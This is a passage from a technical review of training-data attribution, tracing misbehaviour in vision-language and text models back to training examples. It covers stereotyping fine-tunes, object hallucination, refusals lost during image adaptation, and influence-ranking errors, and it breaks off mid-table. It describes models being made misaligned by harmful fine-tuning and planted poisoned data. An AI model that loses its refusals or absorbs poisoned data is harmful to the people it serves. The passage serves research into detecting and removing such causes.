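Before deleting anything, the developer should break the removal list down by source. A source whose share of the removal list is twice its share of the dataset may be bad, or it may be the safety data. Reading a random sample from near the cut-off is more useful than reading only the top of the list, because the top examples nearly always look convincing and most of the deleted examples are not like them. In preference data, the developer should also check whether the highest-ranked pairs have swapped labels, since correcting those labels reduced the harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs did.

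## Hallucination, stereotyping and lost refusals in vision-language models

Researchers have looked in the training data of vision-language models for the causes of three failures: stereotyping that spreads into general misbehaviour, reports of objects that are not in the picture (object hallucination), and the loss of refusals. Some studies find a correlation between a model's errors and the contents of its training data. Others change the data and retrain the model, which can show that a dataset caused a behaviour but not which of its examples did.

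Training-data attribution has contributed almost nothing to this area so far. Three searches of arXiv found no study that traced misaligned behaviour in a vision-language model to particular training examples and confirmed the result by retraining, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest was *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, which studied ordinary tasks and did not check its ranking of training examples by retraining.

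### Stereotypes that spread

The faces experiment by Gulati and Raval is the clearest case of changed data. They built about 1,800 examples, each with a loaded question about a person in a photograph. The photographs come from UTKFace, a public collection of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each question has two answers, a harmful one that stereotypes the person and a safe one that declines to. Two large models wrote the questions and answers. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B for one pass on the harmful answers from 1,500 of the examples, using LoRA adapters of ranks 8 to 256.

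Gulati and Raval then asked the model 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions, none of them related to the training topic. The model answered each question three times, an LLM judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and Gulati and Raval kept the highest score for each question. At rank 128, these scores averaged 70.71 on the image questions and 41.19 on the text-only questions. The original model scored 1.37.

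Keeping the worst of three answers raises these figures. The average score over all three answers to image questions was 55.23. The original model was also scored on its worst answer of three, so the increase is real, but 70.71 reflects the model's worst behaviour in three attempts rather than its usual behaviour.

Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests underestimate the damage. Image scores were higher than text scores at every rank, and at rank 8 they were 39.12 and 1.19. However, the two tests used different questions. The judge's instructions also count misrepresenting the picture as misalignment, an error that is impossible on a text question. One answer they call completely hallucinated, about a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, scored 95. The image score therefore mixes prejudice with hallucination. An investigator who built φ from this judge's ratings would be looking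 for the sources of both at once, so it would be better to have the judge rate them separately.

Gulati and Raval report that a model trained on 10% harmful and 90% benign examples scored 39.12 ± 1.51 on image questions, more than half the score for entirely harmful data. But they give the same score and margin for the rank-8 model trained on entirely harmful data. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both numbers, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. Their text also describes the 10% result as a 29-fold increase over the original model. This matches 39.12 but doesn't confirm it, because they could have calculated the increase from the wrong number. A small share of harmful data may well do a lot of damage, but how much is uncertain until they correct or confirm the figure.

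All the results come from one base model, and Gulati and Raval report no repeated runs with different seeds. The margins of error are about what the spread of scores across test questions would produce, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. The experiment also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same faces with safe answers, and the zero point on the dose chart is the original model. Some of the machine-written answers, including at least one of the safe ones, are barely grammatical, and training on such text could itself make a model's answers worse.

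*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about surface features of this kind. It put text models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the dataset. Rapid realignment apparently largely disappeared after controlling for the length of the answers. In Gulati and Raval's own realignment, about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated domain lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79. Without a control for length, it is unclear how much of this recovery came from the content of the safe answers.

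Gulati and Raval also computed the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same prompts. Subtracting this vector at layer 20 lowered the score to 50.36 at the best strength, and adding half of it raised the score to 79.17. The vector could therefore serve as a concept vector in an attribution target, though a crude one, because it includes everything that fine-tuning changed, such as tone and length. A vector built from the dataset's paired harmful and safe answers would isolate the stereotyping better.

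Gulati and Raval's claim that the misbehaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace has less support. Ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, but they give no corresponding figure for the original model, whose activations might be just as concentrated.

### Objects that usually appear together

The usual explanation of object hallucination is co-occurrence. Photographs of desks often show a keyboard and a mouse together, so a model trained on many of them may report a mouse whenever the image contains a keyboard. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) applies this idea in its POPE benchmark, whose hardest setting includes questions about the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the picture.

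Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, measured how often hallucinations fit this pattern. They had two models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, describe 2,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. Of the objects LLaVA invented, 20% were the object that appeared most often in the training data with something the caption had already mentioned. For mPLUG-Owl, the figure was 16%.

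These percentages do not measure the share of hallucinations that co-occurrence causes. They could be too low as estimates of that share, because an object's second or third most frequent companion does not count. They could be too high, because people and chairs often appear with so many objects that an invented person or chair would often qualify by chance. Datta and Sundararaman do not report how many correctly named objects meet the same condition, which would give a baseline.

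*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond correlation by editing test pictures. The researchers used an image generator to replace one object in a photograph with another that rarely appears in such a scene, then asked about a different object that was still there. If a model relies on which objects usually appear together, it should overlook the remaining object more often after the change. Accuracy fell in all nine models tested, by between 1.8 and 8.1 points. The researchers also asked about absent objects that usually accompany the one they had removed. Accuracy on these questions rose by 0.2 to 10.2 points, as the co-occurrence account predicts.

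In both cases, however, the models answered "no" more often after the edit, which was wrong in the first case and right in the second. If editing a picture makes models more hesitant to confirm anything, both results would follow without any effect of co-occurrence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that editing can leave visible flaws, and they removed poor images by hand. A better control would replace the object with another that commonly appears in the same scene, so that the picture would have similar flaws but still show objects that usually appear together.

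Even with that control, the experiment would show only that models rely on context, because it changes the pictures given to a trained model and leaves the training data unchanged. Testing the effect of the training data would require weakening the association between two objects in that data, for example by adding photographs of keyboards without mice, and then retraining the model.

### Hallucination on training pictures

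Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tested models on altered copies of pictures from the models' training data. Their benchmark, POPEv2, uses 500 photographs from the COCO training set, which many vision-language datasets include. They covered one object in each photograph with a black rectangle and asked the models, for both the original and the masked version, whether the object was there.

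LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original pictures, but it also answered "yes" for 51% of the masked ones. Larger models did not necessarily make this error less often. In the Qwen2-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model made it on 5.8% of the masked pictures and the 72-billion-parameter model on 35.8%.

Those errors alone do not show that training on these pictures did any harm. Someone who had never seen the photograph might also guess that a black rectangle at the end of a dog's lead hides a dog. In the supplement, Li, Zhou and colleagues report a more informative comparison with a second set, prepared in the same way from COCO's validation pictures, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen in training. The model did better on the unseen pictures. Since the two sets otherwise come from the same source, this suggests that the model partly remembers what the original pictures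 contained. The comparison covers only LLaVA-1.5, so it is weak evidence that models in general hallucinate more on pictures they have seen.

Attribution could test the memory explanation. Let φ be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for a masked picture. If the model has memorised the picture, the training examples that used the original should have high influence scores for φ. An investigator could also remove every example based on 250 of the 500 pictures and retrain the model. Errors should fall for those 250 and stay about the same for the others, which would serve as controls within the same run.

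Even if the model remembers particular pictures, their captions may be accurate. Li, Zhou and colleagues also had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for pictures from its training data. The original captions contained almost no invented objects, but the new ones contained many, so the model had not copied its hallucinations from false captions of those pictures. With image-text mismatch, by contrast, an investigator can look for wrong captions. If co-occurrence is responsible, the most influential examples for an invented computer mouse may be thousands of accurate descriptions of desks, and deleting them would remove good data.

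### Unlearning the model's own errors

Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the errors inside LLaVA-1.5-7B as well as in its data. They trained linear probes to detect dogs from the model's activations, then tested them on 177 pictures with the dog masked. The probes were right in at least about 95% of cases at every layer tested, while the model's own answers were right in 80.8%. The team concludes that the errors come mainly from the output head, the final matrix, which turns activations into next-token scores.

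The comparison does not isolate the output head. Each probe averaged activations over many positions, whereas the head uses only the last position, which the information may not have reached. The correct answer was also "no" for every picture in the test, so a probe that tended to predict "no" would have scored well while using little information from the pictures.

The proposed remedy, Obliviate, starts with the captions the model writes for its training pictures. It finds the phrases that mention invented objects and trains the model to make those phrases less likely. At the same time, it trains on the correct captions and other ordinary examples so that the model keeps its ability to write. It changes only the output head, which contains about 2% of the parameters.

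Obliviate reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with invented objects from 46.7% to 34.7%. On POPEv2, the model's correct answers for masked pictures rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, partly because it answered "no" more often. The published scores imply that correct answers for the original pictures, where the objects were present, fell from 95.4% to 82.0%. Overall accuracy still improved, from 72.2% to 83.1%. Captions changed much less in newer models, and for Qwen2-VL-7B the share with invented objects fell only from 15.7% to 15.3%.

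Obliviate adds evidence that changing the output head can reduce hallucination. This is consistent with the fault lying in the head but does not prove it, because a change there could also compensate for an error that arises earlier. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from unlearning. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried three strengths for the unlearning term but did not report a run with a strength of zero, in which the head would train only on the correct examples.

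The result is even more limited as evidence about training data, because Obliviate makes the model's own wrong phrases less likely and leaves the training examples unchanged. It shows that a developer can reduce hallucination without knowing which examples led to it.

### Refusals lost without harmful examples

A vision-language model usually starts as a language model that refuses harmful requests. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to use images weakens those refusals even when the new data are safe. They took the datasets used to train LLaVA, removed every example that a moderation classifier or a detector of indecent images flagged, and used the rest to adapt Llama 2 Chat 7B to images.

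The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer and the share of harmless requests that the model refused. The last two rows are for models trained with VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures, during or after the adaptation.

| Model | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, with images | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 10.4% | not applicable | 68.0% |
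| Adapted on filtered data | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training text and judged the answers. The filter may have missed some harmful examples, but these are less likely to explain the model's harmful answers, because the classifier could recognise harm of that kind and had removed such text from the training data.

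Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the adaptation process rather than the quality of the data, but the data may still have contributed. The adapted model also refused far fewer harmless requests, so it had become less likely to refuse requests of any kind. As in text models, training on many ordinary helpful answers, with almost no refusals among them, could cause this without any single example being responsible.

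The rows with safety examples support this reading. Mixing in safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers to image prompts, so much of that failure seems to come from their absence. An influence ranking cannot include missing examples. It can give negative scores to the few refusals already in the data, which would suggest what to add, but the top-ranked examples may be entirely ordinary.

The damage also depends on which parameters can change. Lee, Kim and colleagues froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusals, and found that the same data weakened safety less. Most of the improvement was on text. Freezing layers 15 to 31 did not prevent the decline, even though the activations in those layers had changed more.

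Vision-language models can stop refusing some malicious requests when an image is added. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,110 malicious requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of them with no image, 56.9% with a blank image, and 61.5% with a harmless photograph that was not needed to answer the request. The model's parameters were the same each time, so most of the increase came from having an image at all, whatever it showed.

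Liu and colleagues found that inputs with images produced activations in a separate region from text-only inputs. They estimated the shift by comparing activations for the same request with and without a meaningless image, then moved the activations back towards the text-only region. Unsafe answers fell to 3.2%. (Their final formula, as printed, has the opposite sign from their derivation and would move the activations further away.) The model evidently still had the ability to refuse, but the image kept it from doing so. This experimental evidence concerns activations, and it does not identify training examples or explain why training had not extended refusals to inputs with images.

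An investigator could still compute influence scores for a lost refusal, with φ as the log-probability of complying minus that of refusing. But if removing the top-ranked 5% of the adaptation data restored refusals no better than removing a random 5%, the investigator could not tell whether the ranking was poor or the influence was spread across too many examples for any small group to matter.

### An attribution test for the faces

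The faces data would suit a first retraining test on a vision-language model because the dataset is small and contains a safe alternative to every harmful answer. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 training examples are harmful. An investigator computes influence scores, removes the 150 highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Removing 150 of the 1,500 examples at random would take out about 15 of the 150 harmful ones and leave 135 among 1,350, which is still 10%. If 80% of the 150 top-ranked examples are harmful, removing those instead leaves 30 harmful examples, or 2.2%. The 80% is an assumption, since precision in the text experiments by Li and colleagues ranged from chance to nearly 100%, depending on the method. It may be too high if the benign examples are safe answers to the same loaded questions, because attribution methods were less accurate on text when the data included refusals.

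How far the misalignment score would fall depends on the effect of very small doses, which Gulati and Raval did not measure. The table gives two estimates. The first uses a straight line between the original model's score of 1.37 and the reported 39.12 at 10% harmful data. The second assumes that the power curve through the reported scores at 10% and 100% also holds below 10%, so that the score is proportional to the harmful share raised to the power 0.257.

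| Examples removed | Harmful examples left | Harmful share | Score, straight line | Score, power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 at random | 135 | 10% | 39 | 39 |
| Top 150, 50% precision | 75 | 5.6% | 22 | 34 |
| Top 150, 80% precision | 30 | 2.2% | 10 | 27 |
| Top 150, 100% precision | 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

On the power curve, removing the examples picked by a ranking that finds four fifths of the harmful ones lowers the score by less than a third. If 30 harmful examples do almost as much damage as 135, the score will hardly change. A weak effect after removal is therefore not enough to reject the ranking. These figures are rough, particularly because the 39.12 may come from a different experiment.

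To interpret the result, the investigator needs to know how a small number of harmful examples affects this model. One way to find out is to train on sets of 1,350 examples that include 0, 15, 30, 75 or 135 harmful ones, chosen at random. If the filtered model scores about the same as a model trained with 30 random harmful examples, the ranking separated harmful data from the rest but did not place the more damaging examples higher. A lower score would suggest that filtering removed the most damaging examples, and a higher score would suggest that it left them in.

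Adding harmful examples could be a more sensitive test than removing them, because the score probably rises fastest at small doses. The investigator would build two datasets from the same 1,335 benign examples, adding the 15 highest-ranked harmful examples to one and the 15 lowest-ranked to the other. With the five dose levels and the filtered set, that makes eight datasets, or 96 runs at 12 seeds per dataset. Each run takes only 338 updates at Gulati and Raval's batch size of 4.

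The safe answers also make it possible to test the ranking by correcting examples. Replacing the harmful answers among the top 150 with safe ones would leave 30 harmful examples out of 1,500, or 2%, without changing the photographs, the questions or the length of training. Correcting 150 random examples in the same way would leave 9% harmful.

Because the stereotypes are explicit, an LLM judge would probably find nearly all 150 harmful answers. Attribution could also rank them, and comparing the 15 highest-ranked answers with the 15 lowest-ranked would show whether the ranking is right.

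## How influence rankings go wrong and how to detect it

Every attribution method returns a full ranking, even when it is wrong. Retraining is the best test, but an investigator can often spot a fault and work out its cause before retraining. The evidence for this comes from text models and small classifiers, not vision-language models.

### Irrelevant examples rank high

When the top-ranked examples seem unrelated to the behaviour, either the method has failed or the examples matter in an unexpected way. To tell these apart, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style text models. One model in each pair learned from a full corpus, and the other from the same corpus without sentences showing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the other got wrong, since the missing sentences probably explained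 the difference. They then ranked about 5 million sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus their influence on an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten showed the pattern or fact.

The table gives the best result among three methods for the largest models, which had trained on about 5 billion tokens.

| Pattern or fact | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of the top ten |
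|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |
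| Facts, Wikipedia | the same | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. For reflexives, however, BM25 got all of its top ten right just by matching words.

Size made a clear difference only for reflexives, where smaller models trained on less text gave better precision. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that larger models draw on a wider range of related sentences. Alternatively, the small models may have barely learned the pattern. The smallest chose the right pronoun 58.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and removing the reflexive sentences raised its accuracy by 3.6 points. Many of the differences between the two small models on individual test items may therefore be due to chance, and the high precision may reflect little more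 than matching the word "himself".

A low figure in the table does not prove that the method failed. Many of the other top-ranked sentences offered indirect support, as "the boy hurt his knee" does for "the boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found by retraining that such indirect evidence affects a model's grammar. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues counted sentences that mentioned only one as misses. But when they trained the second model, they also removed such sentences for less common names, so some of the misses may have helped teach the fact.

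Some of the irrelevant results do come from the method. About 22% of the top-ten results for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length. Suppose each token in a sentence contributes a gradient of length 1, these gradients are at right angles to each other, and only the city's token matches the target. The dot product with the target is then 1, however long the sentence is. After scaling, the score is the cosine similarity, which is 1/√n for a sentence of n tokens, or 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.2 for 25. Cosine similarity therefore favours short examples, though it protects against outliers with large gradients.

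An investigator can check for length bias by comparing the lengths of the top-ranked examples with those of the whole dataset. The target should also contrast the bad answer with a similar acceptable one, because for reflexives and for words that need a negation, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant examples. If the top-ranked examples still look irrelevant, the investigator should retrain without them before dismissing them. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, so their exact percentages may change in another run.

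### Methods disagree

Two reasonable attribution methods can rank training data very differently for the same output. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 text models made by fine-tuning seven base models on five datasets. Between them, the methods used gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from separate embedding models, and shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings.

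Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods that used the same source of information. Among pairs that used different sources, only those that matched a method based on shared words with one based on embeddings exceeded 65%. They conclude that an investigator who needs a less computationally demanding substitute for a method should choose one of the same type.

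Even that may be unsafe. Gradient similarity and the influence function had a negligible average rank correlation, although each predicted the other's choices between pairs well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of documents. But they fitted a separate predictor for each test output, and the predictor could learn to reverse the order. Its accuracy is therefore roughly

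(1 + |τ|) / 2,

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two methods order alike minus the share they order oppositely. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of either 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is still near zero, the methods probably agree on some outputs and give nearly opposite rankings on others. A substitute that sometimes reverses the order could lead a developer to delete exactly the wrong examples.

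Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results to see why the methods differed. BM25 often matched templates that recurred across prompts. The gradient, activation and embedding methods often grouped refusals with unrelated answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date, so an investigator looking for the source of a refusal might find those answers near the top of the ranking.

The study did not include retraining, so it cannot show which method was right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit such disagreement by choosing the method that supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. For example, a company that wanted to clear a data supplier could try twelve methods and publish only the ranking that placed the supplier's examples lowest.

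To prevent this, investigators should commit to the method, the target φ and the damping before they see any scores, and publish results from at least one other type of method. If the two methods disagree, investigators can retrain the model twice, once without the examples that only the first method ranks highly and once without those that only the second ranks highly, and compare the resulting models. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because two rankings can share a fault, as they did when MOSAIC's curvature estimate had almost no effect.

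### The training path matters

Attribution methods that follow a training run can still misrepresent it. Deng and colleagues measured the error by leaving one example out of one update, replaying the rest of the run with the same batches, and comparing the actual change in loss with the predicted change. They divide the error into three sources: a formula that does not match the training procedure, approximations within the formula, and computing effects such as rounding. The error from rounding was small.

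The largest mismatch came from the optimiser, because the usual formulas assume plain gradient descent rather than AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the step by the square root of the average of squares. Leaving out an example therefore changes the size of later steps as well as the direction of the current one. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that accounts for how leaving out an example changes both averages.

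The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

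The AdamW formula did better in every setting, but the percentage gains can be misleading. The ranking in the first row improved sixfold but is still almost useless.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the model's response as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example. In two small image networks, rankings of examples within one step were almost perfect near the end of training but much worse near the beginning. The scores are therefore least reliable for the examples the model saw first, which is a problem if the unwanted behaviour formed early.

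Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. For parameter i at step t, the new error is roughly proportional to

ηₜ (‖d‖² / √vᵢ + [Hₜd]ᵢ² / vᵢ),

where d is the predicted shift of the parameters so far, Hₜ is the curvature, and vᵢ is AdamW's average squared gradient. Carrying these errors forward to the end of the run gives an estimate for each example. On the small image networks, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89. An investigator could use it to mark the scores that deserve least trust, though nobody has yet tested it on a language model.

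Deng and colleagues give practical guidelines for choosing data during training. At each step, the developer draws a batch of candidates, predicts how each would affect the validation loss K steps later, and trains on the best. A larger K captures more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error. On handwritten digits, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Deng and colleagues therefore advise tuning K together with the learning rate. They also advise matching the prediction formula to the optimiser. In all four settings they tried, choosing data during training with a small K did at least as well as scoring examples over the whole run and retraining. They add that scoring over the whole run may still be competitive when the learning rate is small or the run is short.

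An investigator tracing a behaviour has to work backwards from a finished model, so these guidelines do not apply directly. But measuring φ at saved checkpoints shows when the behaviour appeared, and scoring examples just before that point keeps the horizon short. Replaying the run several times, each time leaving out one high-scoring or low-scoring example, then tests whether the formula fits the training procedure. A good match still applies only to that run, and Paulo and colleagues found that scores from different seeds agreed well but not perfectly.

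### The model already had the behaviour, or fits the data poorly

Fine-tuning data can receive high scores for a behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning began. Scores also change as training proceeds. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, proposed a correction for each problem. If s(θ) is the influence score of an example computed at parameters θ, their corrected score is

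(1/N) Σᵢ s(θᵢ) − β s(θ₀),

where θ₁ to θ_N are checkpoints from successive passes through the data and θ₀ is the model before fine-tuning. They call the averaging "denoise" and the subtraction "debias". The constant β sets how much to subtract.

To test the correction, they planted false information in XSum, a set of 204,054 news articles with short summaries. They replaced England with China in half of the summaries that mentioned England, and made three similar swaps with other places. About 2% of the examples contained a planted error. They fine-tuned text models of about 7 billion parameters and collected 50 summaries that repeated the error and 50 that did not. They then tried to recover the planted examples, using the difference between the two groups as the target.

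For the England swap in Llama 2, the corrected score reached an AUC of 93.5%. This fell to 84.8% without averaging and 67.9% without subtraction. BM25 reached 78.4%, while TRAK and two other gradient methods reached only 59% to 61%. The paper's headline average of 91.64% covers only Llama 2, and the Mistral average is about 87%.

Subtraction clearly helped in this test, but the reason is uncertain. Wu and colleagues derive the subtraction from the fact that training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, then replace an unknown matrix in the derivation with a single number, β. TracIn would add the score at θ₀ rather than subtract it, because that score predicts the effect of the first training step. An example that taught the model an error in the first few steps could lose much of its score under subtraction. Subtraction may work here because it removes the effect of the general resemblance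 between news articles, which is present before fine-tuning and unrelated to the planted error. The test measured recovery but did not measure the effect of removing the examples.

The investigator should test for the behaviour in the model before fine-tuning and compute influence scores both before and after. If the behaviour is already present before fine-tuning, it probably comes from earlier data. If the ranking hardly changes after fine-tuning, it may reflect similarities between texts rather than anything the model learned from them. The investigator can also check for poor fit by comparing rankings from several checkpoints. If the rankings change greatly between neighbouring checkpoints, no single checkpoint's ranking should be trusted.

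### Scores do not add up

Developers usually delete examples in groups, and the usual estimate of a group's effect is the sum of its members' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier that satisfies the assumptions behind influence functions. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. However, the sums usually underestimated the size of the effect, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

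The underestimate arises because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing a group also removes the resistance that its examples provided, so the parameters move further than predicted. Koh and colleagues worked this out for a group of identical copies:

actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − c),

where c is the share of the curvature in the copies' direction that the copies themselves supply. If fifty near-identical face examples supply 80% of it, the actual effect of removing them is about five times the sum of their scores.

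This can also change the order of groups. Suppose group A has a summed score of 1 and supplies 80% of the curvature in its direction, while group B has a summed score of 2 and supplies 10%. Removing A has an effect of about 5 and removing B about 2.2, so A matters more despite its lower score. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets on which predicted and actual effects were poorly correlated, and others on which they had opposite signs. They left open whether the good results on real data would carry over to neural networks.

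Later results suggest that they often do not. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of datasets and small models. The correlation between summed scores and retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. They added a second term, so that the predicted change in a target f from removing a group S became

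(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u.

Here u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z) over the group, and H_f is the curvature of the target. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second term depends on pairs of examples and is large when both push the target in the same way. Including the second term raised the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

The same problem affects choosing data to add, except that the sum of individual scores now overestimates the effect, because a second copy adds little to the first. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that picking the highest individual scores counts near-duplicates more than once. Heo and colleagues used influence scores to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on each of seven ordinary tasks. Choosing the highest individual scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared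 with 63.0 for random examples and 66.9 when the second term was included. On school maths, the highest individual scores gave 19.4, random examples 46.8, and scores with the second term 52.7.

Interactions between training examples also matter for misbehaviour. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, training on a random 5% of the bad advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. Fixed scores that add up cannot account for this, because they would give a random 5% only a twentieth of the total effect on average. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot reveal interactions between types of examples.

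To detect redundancy among the top-ranked examples, the investigator should group similar ones and remove whole groups of increasing size. If the measured effect of removal grows faster than the sum of their influence scores, the examples are probably redundant. Checking for near-duplicates first may explain a surprising result.

### High scores without a change in behaviour

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful exchanges mixed with different numbers of harmless ones, then traced the model's harmful answers back to the training examples. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful. LiSSA and DataInf are two approximations of the influence function.

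| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last row, gradient similarity and LiSSA did far worse than random guessing, which would be right 8% of the time. But harmful examples made up 13% to 14% of their top 20, slightly more than chance. This suggests that a few harmless examples with very large gradients nearly always came first. If so, using cosine similarity would have removed much of the problem.

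Li and colleagues also object, more fundamentally, that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. On this view, a large influence score could accompany a negligible change in what the model does. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data each moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the first changed the success rate of harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points and the second by 90.71 points.

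The experiment does not show this. An influence score measures only movement that affects φ, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores.

However, a large change in φ may not noticeably change the model's behaviour. For example, if φ is the log-probability of one long harmful answer, an increase from −120 to −110 makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely, but the model will still practically never write it. A score can therefore predict φ correctly without being useful for predicting how often the model misbehaves.

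Li and colleagues offer a third explanation, that the curvature correction has almost no effect in large models. They argue that the curvature matrix is nearly zero in most directions, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ. That explains why their methods with and without curvature gave similar results. But the approximation holds in every direction only if the damping λ is much larger than the curvature, and the training gradients tend to lie in directions where the curvature is not zero. The argument is therefore a warning about heavy damping and poor approximations, but it does not show that curvature can never help.

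The retraining tests of 2026 contradict Li and colleagues' general conclusion. Paulo and colleagues used an influence ranking to both raise and lower the rate of misaligned answers, and Reddy and colleagues made several models safer with a gradient filter. Both used better targets than a single harmful answer, and Paulo and colleagues also used EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not test. Other experiments, including Epifano's on medical advice, have been less favourable, so success still depends on the method, the target and the data. Li and colleagues were right that influence functions are often poor at recognising harmful examples and that comparing activations does this better, but their results do not rule out using influence scores to predict the effects of training.

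After retraining, the investigator should measure both φ and the rate of the behaviour. If φ changes as predicted but the behaviour does not, φ is the wrong target. If neither changes more than it does after removing random data, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining data may be enough to produce the behaviour.

### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
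| Irrelevant examples rank high | Shared wording, scaling that favours short texts, or real indirect influence | Compare lengths, use the difference between two answers as the target, then remove the examples and retrain |
| Methods disagree | They use different information, or one reverses the order | Fix the method in advance, then retrain without the examples they disagree about |
| Scores do not match a replayed run | Wrong optimiser, high learning rate, or many later steps | Leave single examples out of one update and replay the run |
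| Scores are similar before and after fine-tuning | The behaviour is older, or the texts merely resemble each other | Measure the behaviour and the scores in the original model |
| Rankings change between checkpoints | The model fits the data poorly or unevenly | Compare several checkpoints |
| A group's effect differs from its summed scores | Near-duplicates or other interactions | Remove whole groups of increasing size |
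| φ changes but the behaviour does not | The target does not represent the behaviour | Measure both after retraining |

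## What attribution can show about the cause of misbehaviour

Suppose an investigator removes the 300 examples ranked highest by influence, retrains the model with several seeds, and finds that it misbehaves less often than after the removal of 300 random examples. The ranking has passed its retraining test, but the claim that those 300 examples caused the misbehaviour could mean four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

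| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
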